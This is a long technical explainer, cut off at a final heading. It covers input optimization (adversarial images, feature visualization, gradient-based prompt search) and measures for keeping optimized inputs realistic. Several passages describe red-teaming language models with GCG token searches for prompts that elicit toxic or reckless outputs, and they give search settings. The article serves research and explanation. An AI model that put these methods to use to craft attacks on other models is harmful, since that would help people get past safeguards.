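# Hard constraints and soft penalties for keeping optimized inputs realistic

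## What input optimization is and why it produces unrealistic inputs

Input optimization is a way of studying or attacking a trained machine-learning model by searching for an input that makes it behave in a particular way. The search changes only the input, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a prompt, and leaves the model fixed. Researchers use it to find images that a classifier mislabels, to learn what some internal part of a network responds to, and to find prompts that make a language model give harmful answers. If nothing keeps the input realistic, the search tends to produce images that look like static and prompts that read like gibberish, which nobody would give the model in ordinary use.

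A neural network is a long formula that takes in an input and a large set of weights. Training adjusts the weights: an algorithm works out how a small change in each weight would change the network's error, then nudges all of them the way that lowers it. The same calculus works with the roles reversed. Hold the weights still, pick a score that depends on the model's response (the probability of the label "cat", for instance), and work out how a small change in each pixel would change that score. The resulting list of numbers, one per pixel, is the gradient of the score with respect to the input. Then move the input a little way along it:

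$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \nabla_x f(x)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $f$ is the score and $\eta$ is a small step size. Gradient ascent repeats this step until the score is high enough or stops rising. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the rule for the case where $f$ is the activation of a single unit in the network, and warns that gradient ascent can only be expected to find a local maximum, where the score is higher than for nearby inputs but may not be the highest possible.

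### One procedure, three uses

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The score to maximize is the model's error on the correct label. In *Optimizing inputs*, a lecture on deep learning, Fleuret maximizes this score on AlexNet, an early image classifier, starting from a photograph of a Weimaraner dog. The label becomes "Labrador retriever" after two steps, "brush kangaroo" after five, and "sundial" after seven, where it stays. The final image differs from the original by about 1% of the original's overall magnitude, and a person can't see a real difference. A photograph of a desktop computer became a "desk" with a change of 0.27%. The effect depends almost entirely on the direction of the change, because when Fleuret tried 1,000 random changes twice as large, none of them altered the label.

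Researchers use the same climb to explain models, but with a different score. A model feature is a neuron, or a direction in the network's internal activations, whose strength researchers can measure on any input. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so much recent work targets the features of a sparse autoencoder instead. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) describes a sparse autoencoder as a tool that learns to break activations down into many directions, with few active at once and each ideally standing for one concept. If the score is a feature's strength and the climb starts from random noise, it should end in a picture of whatever the feature detects.

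Looking up the photographs that activate a feature most is simpler than optimizing an input. But *Feature Visualization* (2017), a detailed article on the technique, explains that photographs contain many things at once, and that optimization can separate what causes the activation from what merely tends to appear alongside it. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) used optimization this way in *Probing the Probes*, on a direction they had trained to detect cars. The optimized image showed road and vegetation, so the direction apparently responded to the scenery too.

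Another kind of explanation identifies the smallest change to an input that would change the decision. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) formulates this search for image classifiers as finding the shortest change that makes some wrong class outscore the right one while every pixel stays within its legal range. The same search produces adversarial examples, and the paper uses it for that purpose. The smallest change that flips an image classifier's decision is usually invisible, which makes it useless as an explanation to a person. A useful explanation requires the change to meet some further condition besides being small.

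Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) treats red-teaming a language model as a search for prompts that induce a specified behavior, such as a hallucination or a harmful answer. *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) had earlier framed this task as an optimization problem. One example is searching for a harmless prompt that starts with a celebrity's name and leads the model to continue with something toxic.

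### Searching over text

The procedure has to change for text. A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and converts each token into an embedding, a vector of numbers that the rest of the network computes on. A pixel can be made slightly brighter, but no token lies a hundredth of the way from "dog" to "cat". Some early attempts moved the embeddings freely and then replaced each one with the nearest real token. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) point out in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* that this replacement can leave the feature barely active.

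A widely used alternative, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses the gradient only to choose which token swaps to try. It estimates from the gradient how much placing each vocabulary token at each position in the prompt would raise the score. The estimate is rough because a gradient describes the effect of small changes, and swapping a token is a large one. So the algorithm shortlists the most promising tokens at each position, builds a batch of prompts that each differ from the current one by a single swap, runs the model on all of them, and keeps the best. Thompson and colleagues, whose algorithm extends GCG, shortlisted 512 tokens per position, tried 32 variants of each twelve-token prompt per round, and ran 300 rounds.

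### What comes back

*Feature Visualization* reports that optimizing an image without restrictions produces noise and meaningless fine-grained patterns to which the network responds strongly. Tuning the step size doesn't help. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, had the same problem inside Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Every feature in their tuning runs collapsed into noise unless they started from an image that already looked plausible.

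In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied how input optimization produces unrealistic images. They started from random noise and changed it to raise the probability of a class until the classifier was more than 90% confident. For ordinary classifiers, the resulting images still look like noise to a person. They repeated the experiment with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption. For a vague caption such as "an image of a cat", a real photograph typically scores about 0.3 and white noise about 0.25. The optimized images reached 0.6 and still looked like noise. Optimization also reached 0.6 for a caption of random keystrokes.

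For text, Thompson and colleagues recorded how a prompt changes as the search gives more weight to the score and less to readability. The score in the table below is the activation of one neuron in Pythia-12B, an open language model. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, token by token, under a language model. Twelve-token snippets of Pythia's training text have a perplexity of around 40.

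| Activation | Perplexity | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 42 | HRC) and other discoursing members held a meeting |
| 2.59 | 82 | HRC) and other discoursing agencies. In Chap |
| 4.71 | 549 | HRC) and other discoursing organizationsPosted In |
| 6.71 | 156,520 | OPLE COURT) st Additional Attours shinelicense Copyright Sent |

The first prompt is odd, but it is English. The last isn't anything.

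The gibberish is sometimes partly readable. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes a GCG search for 20-token system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a user's request) that would push models towards reckless advice. All 18 prompts asked for wrong or misleading advice, in legible fragments such as "WRONG advice" and "Produce misinformation" scattered among unreadable tokens. A search can also produce nonsense made of ordinary words. Graham and colleagues searched for a sentence that, when added to a story about a politician's healthcare plan, would make the model more likely to have economists call the plan "rash" than "sound". Even with a penalty on unnatural text, the search returned "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache", which works because a rash is also a skin condition.

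### Why the search leaves real data behind

Real inputs fill very little of the space in which the search can move. *GradID* (2025) compares them to a crumpled sheet of paper in a room. Locating a point on the sheet takes three coordinates, but the sheet has only two dimensions. A small color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates, and nearly every setting of them looks like static. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, found that 216 directions account for 95% of the variation in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of such images. Using a measure that allows for crumpling, Salvatore and colleagues estimated that the images of any one class have about 20 dimensions. Realistic text is also a tiny fraction of what the search can reach. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a common size, allows about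 10<sup>56</sup> prompts of twelve tokens, and hardly any of them are sentences.

Training settles the model's behavior on the sheet and leaves much of the rest of the room to chance. Melamed and colleagues prove a simple version of this, for a network with two layers, of which training adjusts only the first, and for data that lie in a flat subspace. Each training step changes a neuron's incoming weights by some combination of the training inputs. If no training input has any component in a certain direction, the weights in that direction never move, and they keep the random values they had before training began. On real data these leftovers have no effect at all. Off the data they give the output a slope. With high probability, the part of the gradient that points out of the data subspace has a length of at least

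$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{2m}\cdot\frac{\ell}{d}}$$

where $\ell$ of the $d$ input dimensions lie outside the data and $k$ of the $m$ neurons are active. So the guaranteed slope in directions that carry no information gets steeper as the data fill less of the space. Under further assumptions they also prove that a small step in those directions flips the label. Smaller random weights at the start of training, or a penalty on large weights during it, reduce the effect.

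Real data are not flat and real networks are deeper, so the theorem shows a mechanism but not how much of the problem it explains. Whatever the cause, the optimizer follows the gradient, which has an entry for every pixel, and nothing in the update rule favors the few directions along which real images vary. Salvatore and colleagues measured the region that their optimization runs reached in a standard ImageNet classifier. For a single class, it spread over more than 130,000 of the 150,528 available dimensions. Part of that figure must come from the starting points, since random noise already varies in every direction. Still, runs from almost anywhere in the space can reach a confident "cat" classification without passing near an image of a cat. Paiton and colleagues also found wrong labels close to real photographs. Around CIFAR-10 images, 50 mutually perpendicular directions each led to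 a wrong label, and in ordinarily trained networks the changes were still too small to notice.

An optimized input can also leave the data in a second way, by moving too far in a direction where training did determine the model's response. A classifier learns to tell classes apart, which doesn't require learning how common an input is. Fleuret gives the example of guessing sex from height. A person three meters tall would be far more likely to be a man than a person of two meters, so a search for the most convincingly male height goes beyond the height of any man who has ever lived. Szokalski and Modrzejewski saw a similar overshoot in a neuron whose activation normally peaked between 3 and 5. The optimized image, a jumble of eyes, paws and fur, drove it to 14.3.

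Researchers have not settled how much of this comes from geometry and how much from the design of the networks. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports that adversarial examples consistently become easier to construct as the number of input dimensions grows, but leaves open whether the shape of the data or the architecture is responsible. Architecture clearly affects how the noise looks. *Feature Visualization* traces part of the noise to layers that shrink the image as it passes through the network, which create a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. But token searches also drift toward unrealistic inputs in language models, which have no such layers. The same problem occurs in engineering, where people who have only a fixed set of past measurements often fit a model to them and then optimize a new design against that model. *Rethinking Learnability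 in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) describes how this search wanders to regions where the data are sparse and the model is unreliable.

Researchers have three main ways to keep optimized inputs close to real data. Projection enforces a hard constraint by moving any input that breaks it to the nearest input that satisfies it. Reparameterization searches over short vectors of numbers, which a trained network called a generator turns into realistic images or text. A soft penalty lowers the score in proportion to how unrealistic the input is.

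How realistic an optimized input needs to be depends on its purpose. An unrealistic input is enough to show that a classifier can fail. For red-teaming, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, objects that prompt optimization tends to find very specific attacks that are unlikely to appear in that form in real use. Unrealistic inputs raise a more basic problem when they are used to explain a model. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) trained a simple classifier that tells feature visualizations from natural images with 99.49% accuracy, and found that image networks process the two along largely different paths. An optimized image that drives a feature to three times its normal strength and resembles no photograph may therefore reveal little about how the model handles photographs.

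## What it means for an input to be on-distribution

An input is on-distribution if it resembles what some source of data produces, so judging whether an input is on-distribution requires naming the source. Theis (2024), in *What makes an image realistic?*, gives the example of MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits. A white 7 on a black square is realistic as an MNIST image but not as a photograph.

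### Which distribution

Researchers usually call an input on-distribution when it resembles the training data. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, counts test data as in-distribution when they are consistent with what the model encountered in training. For a deployed model, the inputs it receives in use are often a better reference, and they can differ a lot from the training data. Thompson and colleagues studied a neuron in Pythia-12B that responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.", and their search found that "exmaple" also triggers it. Finding that typo in the training data would have meant scanning a great deal of text, but people often make such mistakes when typing into a chat window.

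The broadest reference distribution includes images of anything physically possible, such as a cow in a swimming pool, even if the training set has no such image. But no dataset samples that distribution, so nobody can quantify how probable an image is under it.

Even when the source is clear, "out-of-distribution" can mean several things. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe two common kinds of shift. A covariate shift changes the input but not its right label, as when cartoons of cats replace photographs of cats. A semantic shift introduces inputs for which the model has no right label, such as an airplane shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), most work in the field concerns semantic shift. Static that a classifier confidently labels "cat"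 fits neither description well. Rare inputs aren't necessarily out-of-distribution, because an outlier can come from a sparse part of the training distribution. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, distinguish four kinds of out-of-distribution data (transformed, related, complement and synthetic) and warn that people may mistake progress on limited cases for general progress.

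### Five meanings of "realistic"

Suppose the source is settled. An input can still match it in at least five ways.

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs that the source can produce. Requiring an input to lie in the support is a very weak condition. A language model gives every string of tokens a probability above zero, and sensor noise gives a camera a tiny chance of producing any picture. The condition rules out inputs only when the source has real gaps, such as February 30 in a database of birth dates.

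A data manifold is a low-dimensional surface inside the space of all possible inputs, like a crumpled sheet of paper in a room. *When Scores Learn Geometry* (2025) adopts the manifold hypothesis, which holds that all real data lie on such a surface. An input near the surface can still be rare, because the source may produce very little data in that region. The same paper shows that a generative model can learn the shape of the surface far more easily than how the data are spread over it. A model that has learned only the shape may produce realistic images in arbitrary proportions. The surface may not have one fixed dimension, since *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* reports that local dimensionality varies significantly with what an image shows.

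Probability density is the probability per unit of volume that a source assigns around a point. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, point out that a density must be integrated over a region to give a probability. Most of the problems described below come from this distinction. The typical set is the region where nearly all samples fall, and it can exclude the point of highest density.

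Finally, an input may look plausible to a person. Fleuret's altered photograph of a dog looks plausible, even though it contains a pattern that a camera would almost never add by accident. Hamdi, Wagner and Gündüz (2025) observe in *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism* that people quickly spot flaws in a single image but miss deviations that show up only across a collection. For example, nobody could tell by sight alone that a set of images is slightly easier to compress than natural images.

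### Why nobody ever samples the densest point

Take a gray image of 100 by 100 pixels, and record each pixel as its deviation from mid-gray. The source picks each of the 10,000 values independently from a standard normal distribution, so its images look like static. The log density of an image $x$ is

$$\log p(x) = -\frac{d}{2}\log 2\pi \;-\; \frac{1}{2}\lVert x\rVert^2, \qquad d = 10{,}000$$

The density depends only on distance from the origin, which is a flat gray image, and is highest there. But a sample's squared distance from the origin is a sum of 10,000 squares that average 1 each, so it is about 10,000, give or take 141. Samples therefore lie at a distance of about 100, give or take 0.7. *Learning Energy-Based Models in High-Dimensional Spaces with Multi-scale Denoising Score Matching* (2019) uses the general result that the length of a random Gaussian vector concentrates at $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$,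 where $d$ is the number of coordinates and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of each.

From the formula, the flat gray image has a log density 5,000 nats above that of a typical sample. (One nat is a factor of $e$, about 2.7.) The ratio of the two densities has more than 2,000 digits, yet the source will never produce anything close to flat gray, because the region around it has so little volume. Moving from a distance of 100 from flat gray to a distance of 50 raises the log density by 3,750 nats, but it also shrinks the shell of points at that distance by a factor of $2^{9{,}999}$, or 6,931 nats, which far outweighs the gain in density.

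Adding a reward for log density to a search, in the hope of keeping its images realistic, pulls them toward flat gray. The gradient of $\log p(x)$ is $-x$, so each step along it multiplies the image by a number slightly below 1, and static fades until it no longer resembles anything sampled from the distribution. The reward still pulls toward gray at each step when the search is also optimizing another score.

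Real image models behave similarly. A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, built a sampler that steers such a model toward images with high probability density. On CIFAR-10, the sampler's images had a higher likelihood than all 512 ordinary samples in the comparison, at every noise level they tried. At higher resolution, the images with the highest density were blurry or looked like cartoons, although the training sets contained no cartoons. Blurring real photographs of faces always raised their likelihood, and stronger blur raised it more.

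Karczewski and colleagues also found that the likelihood was higher for images that contain less information, as measured by the size of the compressed file. The correlation was 97% on 192 photographs at seven levels of blur. Since blur affects both quantities, the correlation among sharp photographs alone may be weaker.

For text, the usual measure is cross-entropy, the average surprise per token under a language model:

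$$H(t) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

One word repeated over and over is the text equivalent of a flat gray image. After the same word has appeared eight times in a row, a model assigns a high probability to a ninth, so another repetition adds almost no surprise. Graham and colleagues report that very low cross-entropy is often a sign of such repetition, and that generic sentences also tend to have low cross-entropy.

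### Density models that prefer foreign images

Density has another defect: it depends on how one writes the data down. Theis takes a source whose values follow an exponential distribution, which is densest at zero. Replace each value $x$ by $y = e^{-x}$ and every value of $y$ between 0 and 1 is equally dense. The source is the same as before, and only the units are new. In general

$$p_Y(y) = p_X(x)\left|\frac{dx}{dy}\right|$$

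so stretching the scale somewhere thins the density there. An image file can store the amount of light at each pixel or a value adjusted for the eye's response, and the factor applies at every pixel. Over thousands of pixels, this choice can decide which of two images is denser. A further problem arises if the data really lie on a thin surface. A density over the surface and a density over the surrounding space are different kinds of quantity, and *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) warns that comparing their values is meaningless.

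These issues matter in practice because a trained model can assign higher density to foreign data than to data from its own source. Nalisnick and colleagues found this with Glow, a model that maps each image reversibly to a vector of noise and can therefore compute an exact density. They trained it on CIFAR-10, which shows animals and vehicles, and then scored photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and house numbers 2.389, where lower means higher density. Over 3,072 dimensions, that difference means the model assigns a house number about $2^{3{,}300}$ times the density of a CIFAR-10 image.

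The same reversal appeared when a model trained on clothing photographs was tested on handwritten digits, and in two other families of models, variational autoencoders and PixelCNNs. It did not appear when a Glow model trained on house numbers was tested on CIFAR-10 images.

Glow's log density has two parts, one for the noise vector and one for how much the mapping stretches space around the image. The stretching term accounted for the higher density of the house numbers, but a version of Glow with constant stretching also gave them higher density than CIFAR-10 images. For that version, Nalisnick and colleagues could explain the gap largely by where the two datasets are centered and how widely they vary, with house numbers varying less. The static example has the same flaw, since lowering the contrast of any sample raises its density.

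*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) summarizes the later disagreement about the cause. Some researchers blame the gap between high density and the typical set. Others reject that explanation and blame errors in the trained models. A third group argues that low-level features such as texture dominate the likelihood and differ little between datasets. In the Gaussian example, the density is known exactly and flat gray still scores highest, so better training cannot remove the whole problem, though training errors may still explain much of its size in a particular model. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists five families of proposed repairs, including likelihood ratios and corrections for image complexity. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) addresses why the failure is uncommon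 in tables of records.

The internal features of the classifier under study are not a reliable test of whether an input is on-distribution. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs by measuring how far the network's features for them lay from its features for the training images. The test scored 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network had not learned features that separate cats from dogs because it did not need them to tell cats from trucks.

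In a larger experiment, Li and colleagues kept only the feature directions that best detected a given foreign dataset, and detection improved by more than ten percentage points on average. However, the directions that helped detect one foreign dataset made others harder to detect. This is a problem for input optimization, because nobody knows in advance what the search will find. Geirhos and colleagues could separate feature visualizations from photographs almost perfectly because they had examples of both. Theis considers it significantly harder to build a measure that withstands optimization than one that only detects flaws, since the first must detect every unrealistic input that the search might reach.

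### Typicality and universal critics

If samples all have nearly the same log density, an obvious repair is to require that value instead of the highest one. For a sequence of $n$ independent symbols from a source $P$, the typical set is

$$A_\delta = \left\{ x : \left| -\frac{1}{n}\log P(x) - H \right| < \delta \right\}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the source, its average surprise per symbol, and $\delta$ is a tolerance. As $n$ grows, the chance that a sample falls inside approaches 1. This repair excludes flat gray and endless repetition. It lets in a great deal else, as Theis shows with a fair coin. Every sequence of ten tosses has the same probability, so the typical set contains all of them, including ten heads in a row. For Gaussian static, the condition fixes the distance from the origin and nothing more, so an optimizer can satisfy it by adjusting the contrast of any image.

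Four images show how the notions separate. All of them lie in the support of the static source.

| Image | Distance from flat gray | Log density compared with a typical sample | In the typical set? | Looks like static? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat gray | 0 | +5,000 nats | No | No |
| A sample from the source | about 100 | about 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Every pixel one unit above mid-gray | 100 | 0 | Yes | No |
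| A sample with 10% more contrast | about 110 | about −1,050 nats | No | Yes |

Theis argues that neither probability nor typicality is the right test of whether an input came from $P$. Both describe how the input would rank if it came from $P$, but deciding whether it did requires comparing $P$ with other explanations. A stricter kind of typicality, which compares how often each symbol occurs with how often it should, doesn't make this comparison either. For a single image, it reduces to the image's probability.

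The alternative that Theis proposes is a universal critic, which information theorists know as randomness deficiency:

$$U(x) = -\log_2 P(x) - K(x)$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to write $x$ in the code that best suits the source. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest computer program that prints $x$. If a program that prints $x$ is much shorter than the encoding of $x$ in that code, then $x$ has a pattern that the source doesn't account for, and $U$ is large.

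For the static source, with each pixel rounded to the nearest tenth of a unit, a typical sample takes about 53,700 bits in the source's code. It has no pattern, so no program much shorter than that can print it, and $U$ is near zero. Flat gray is the most probable image, but its deficiency is very large because it takes about 46,500 bits in the source's code, while the program "print 10,000 zeros" takes a few dozen. The uniformly brighter image, which is in the typical set, also has a very large deficiency. The static with extra contrast, which would fool a person, has a deficiency of roughly 100 bits, because a code that allows for the change saves about 140 bits and describing the change uses some of that saving.

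A large score is strong evidence that an input did not come from the source $P$. Hamdi and colleagues define a critic as any score $\delta(x)$ for which the average of $2^{\delta(x)}$ over samples from $P$ is at most 1, so the chance that a genuine sample scores 20 bits or more is less than one in a million. The universal critic does nearly as well as any other computable test that compares $P$ with one rival source. It falls short by at most the number of bits needed to describe the rival, and this shortfall matters less as the critic judges more inputs together. Judging inputs together also exposes other faults, such as a generator that always returns the same good photograph, which passes when the critic sees one image but fails when it sees ten.

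No computer can calculate $K(x)$. It would have to run every program shorter than the best one found so far, but some of those run forever, and no general method can tell them from programs that haven't stopped yet.

The size of an image after file compression is a usable substitute for $K(x)$. It can't be smaller than $K(x)$ by more than a fixed amount, so a score based on it may miss a pattern but will rarely indicate one that isn't there. Theis cites an outlier-detection study by Serrà and colleagues (2020), who subtracted each image's compressed size from its negative log-probability and found that the preference for foreign datasets virtually disappeared. This is consistent with the finding by Karczewski and colleagues that simple images get high likelihoods, because the subtraction cancels the advantage of simplicity.

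However, detecting existing off-distribution images is easier than withstanding a search for images that evade detection. Pixels that spell out the digits of pi can be generated by a very short program, but an ordinary compressor compresses them no better than noise. Theis leaves open whether a differentiable version of compressed size could remain reliable as an optimization target.

The best sign that a ratio of this kind can remain useful when inputs are optimized against it comes from score distillation, a method for building 3D models from text. The method adjusts a 3D model until pictures of it have high probability under a diffusion model, given a caption. The scenes were blurry until the method also pushed the pictures away from what is probable across all captions, and a very strong push worked best. Theis interprets this as an accidental universal critic, which compares one source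 with a broad mixture of alternatives. This interpretation is plausible but untested, and the method still tends to produce oversaturated colors.

Hamdi and colleagues developed the idea into "algorithmic realism" for lossy compression. They require that no computable critic's average score grow without limit as the data get longer, whereas earlier theory required the distribution of reconstructions to match the distribution of originals.

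This is a demanding standard. The sequence 101010… has the right share of ones for a fair coin but fails the standard immediately. In 1,000 fair tosses the longest run of heads should be about ten, and sequences people make up fail because their runs are too short. Even so, Hamdi and colleagues prove that a compressor can meet the standard without increasing file size or reducing accuracy. The compressor also needs no random numbers shared between sender and receiver, unless the critic inspects impractically large batches. The universal critic is uncomputable, but this isn't a problem in their setting because only the critic has to do the computation. A search that uses realism as a constraint needs a measure it can compute, since it must evaluate that measure at every step.

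### Cutoffs for text

In practice, people who optimize prompts measure cross-entropy and pick a cutoff. Thompson and colleagues took twelve-token slices of the Pile, Pythia's training data, and found a mean of 3.7 nats per token with a standard deviation of 1.1. Two standard deviations above the mean is 5.9, so they treated prompts below 6 as within distribution. Graham and colleagues accept values from 3 to 9, a range chosen to match human-written text.

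A twelve-token prompt with cross-entropy $c$ has probability $e^{-12c}$. Probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so a cutoff of cross-entropy $c$ or lower admits at most $e^{12c}$ twelve-token prompts.

| Cross-entropy (nats per token) | Perplexity | Largest possible number of twelve-token prompts at or below it |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7, the average Pile slice | 40 | 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
| 6, the cutoff of Thompson and colleagues | 403 | 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> |
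| 9, the upper limit of Graham and colleagues | 8,103 | 8 × 10<sup>46</sup> |

The last column gives upper bounds on the number of prompts. Raising the cutoff from the average to 6 makes this bound a trillion times larger, and each prompt at the cutoff is about a trillion times less probable than an average slice. A cutoff of 9 is looser still, and is closer to the 10.8 that blind guessing among 50,000 tokens would give than to the Pile average.

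Some odd prompts pass. "company-phone-number,email-address Exsample" scores 3.89, almost exactly average for the Pile, and "canine not running and shown by 1. >The" scores 5.83. Neither is good English, but the Pile includes code and scraped web pages, and a twelve-token slice of it usually starts and stops partway through a passage. These prompts may well resemble the training data, though they don't resemble what people ask a chatbot.

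The range from 3 to 9 is in effect a typical-set test with a very wide tolerance. Its floor excludes most repetition, which a cutoff of 6 with no floor does not. But both rules check only cross-entropy, and a prompt with an ordinary cross-entropy can be unusual in other ways. At a cross-entropy of 4, the optimized prompts of Thompson and colleagues drove the "example" neuron 1 to 1.5 units higher than anything they found in the training data. The choice of cutoff is arbitrary, but cross-entropy does put texts in a sensible order. On a subset of examples, Graham and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between low cross-entropy and human ratings of fluency.

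The two rules also can't be said to differ by exactly 3 nats, because the studies used different models and text lengths. Thompson and colleagues scored twelve-token prompts with Pythia-12B, while Graham and colleagues used Gemma and Llama models and texts of 10 to 100 tokens. The first tokens of a text are hard to predict because they have little context, so short texts average more nats per token than long ones. Models also split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and a stronger model assigns higher probability to ordinary prose. A percentile would be easier to compare across studies. It would rank an optimized prompt among human texts of the same length, from a named source, scored by the same model.

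## Projection and other hard limits on the search

A hard constraint divides inputs into those that the search may return and those that it may not. A cutoff on cross-entropy is one example, and a cap on how far each pixel may move is another. If $C$ is the set of allowed inputs, the problem becomes

$$\max_{x \in C} f(x)$$

Ordinary gradient ascent takes no account of $C$, so its steps can leave the set. Projected gradient ascent corrects this after every step by moving to the nearest allowed point:

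$$x \leftarrow \Pi_C\big(x + \eta\,\nabla_x f(x)\big), \qquad \Pi_C(u) = \arg\min_{v \in C} \lVert u - v \rVert$$

Two common allowed sets, both centered on a real image $x_0$, have simple formulas for the projection. A per-pixel box lets each pixel change by at most $\varepsilon$, so projection clips every pixel separately. A Euclidean ball limits the overall length of the change to $\varepsilon$, so projection shrinks any change that is too long:

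$$\Pi_{\text{box}}(u)_i = \min\big(\max(u_i,\; x_{0,i}-\varepsilon),\; x_{0,i}+\varepsilon\big), \qquad \Pi_{\text{ball}}(u) = x_0 + \frac{u - x_0}{\max\big(1,\; \lVert u-x_0\rVert/\varepsilon\big)}$$

For example, an image might have two pixels, both at 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the gradient is (3, 4) and the step size is 0.02, the step leads to (0.56, 0.58), 0.10 away from the start. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, projecting onto the ball halves the change and gives (0.53, 0.54). Projecting onto the box limits each pixel's change to 0.05 and gives (0.55, 0.55), which changes the direction of the step as well as its length.

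Work on adversarial examples calls this method projected gradient descent (PGD), although the search increases the model's error. The usual version, which Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) give in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so every pixel moves by the same amount, however small its gradient.

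### A ball around a real image

A small ball guarantees that the result is close to a real image, but not that it is realistic. Salvatore and colleagues estimated that the images of one class have about 20 dimensions, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates. If the images of a class form a smooth surface, on average only 20/3,072, or 0.7%, of the squared length of a small random change lies along that surface. Nearly every image in the ball is therefore a photograph plus a faint pattern unrelated to its content.

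This is usually acceptable for adversarial examples, because the ball is meant to stop an image from turning into one of another class and to keep the change imperceptible, as Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) describe in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. If the picture still plainly shows a dog, the classifier's new answer is wrong, even if no camera could have taken the picture.

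The effect of $\varepsilon$ depends heavily on the type of limit. A standard ImageNet input has 150,528 values. A box with $\varepsilon = 0.03$ allows every value to change by 0.03 at once, a Euclidean distance of about 11.6. A Euclidean ball with $\varepsilon = 0.03$ allows a change of less than 0.0001 per value if the search changes all values equally.

### A fixed Fourier spectrum

A ball needs a real image at its center, but feature visualization often starts from noise. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) constrains the image's frequencies instead. The Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of striped wave patterns of different widths and directions. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). In photographs, most of the magnitude is in the broad waves.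 The method from the article *Feature Visualization* also favors broad waves, but on a vision transformer, a large modern type of image network, it produced images with far more fine detail than photographs have.

Their method, MACO, fixes the magnitudes at the average over a set of natural images such as ImageNet and lets the search change only the phases:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(r\,e^{i\varphi}\big), \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \text{ImageNet}}\,\lvert \mathcal{F}(x') \rvert$$

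Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform, $r$ holds the fixed magnitudes and $\varphi$ the free phases. Every choice of $\varphi$ satisfies the constraint, so the search needs no projection step. Fixing the magnitudes also halves the number of values to adjust. MACO leaves the phases free because people in vision experiments recognized objects mainly by phase. MACO also crops the image at random and adds a little noise before each gradient step, so that the result doesn't depend on exact pixel positions.

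Fel and colleagues used MACO to make 500 visualizations on each of three networks, each for one ImageNet class. Six other classifiers recognized the intended class in 48% to 97% of cases, depending on the pair of networks. With the older Fourier method, the range was 20% to 64%. In a study of 174 people, participants guessed which of two partly covered photographs would activate a unit more. Those who had first seen MACO visualizations of the unit guessed better than those who had seen Fourier ones. The Fourier group did not do significantly better than people who had seen no visualizations.

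The fixed spectrum accounts for only part of the improvement. The table gives scores for one network, FlexiViT, with and without the random alterations. The first two columns measure distance from real photographs, so lower is better. The last column is the class score that the search was maximizing.

| Method | Distance from photographs of the class | Distance between the two collections of images (FID) | Class score |
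|---|---|---|---|
| MACO, with crops and noise | 617.9 | 208.1 | 5.05 |
| MACO, without them | 707.3 | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| Older Fourier method, with its alterations | 673.3 | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| Older Fourier method, without them | 735.9 | 312.5 | 12.4 |

Without cropping and noise, the two methods score about the same, and MACO is slightly worse on one measure. So on this network the fixed spectrum helps mostly when combined with those alterations.

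This is less surprising given that the constraint fixes only the magnitude at each frequency. MACO starts from random phases, and an image with natural magnitudes and random phases looks like clouds, even though it fully satisfies the constraint. Almost every real photograph violates the constraint, because few have exactly the average magnitude at every frequency. Fel and colleagues add that a visualization may have to leave the natural spectrum to reveal some of what a network has learned, including reliance on spurious cues.

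### Records that obey rules

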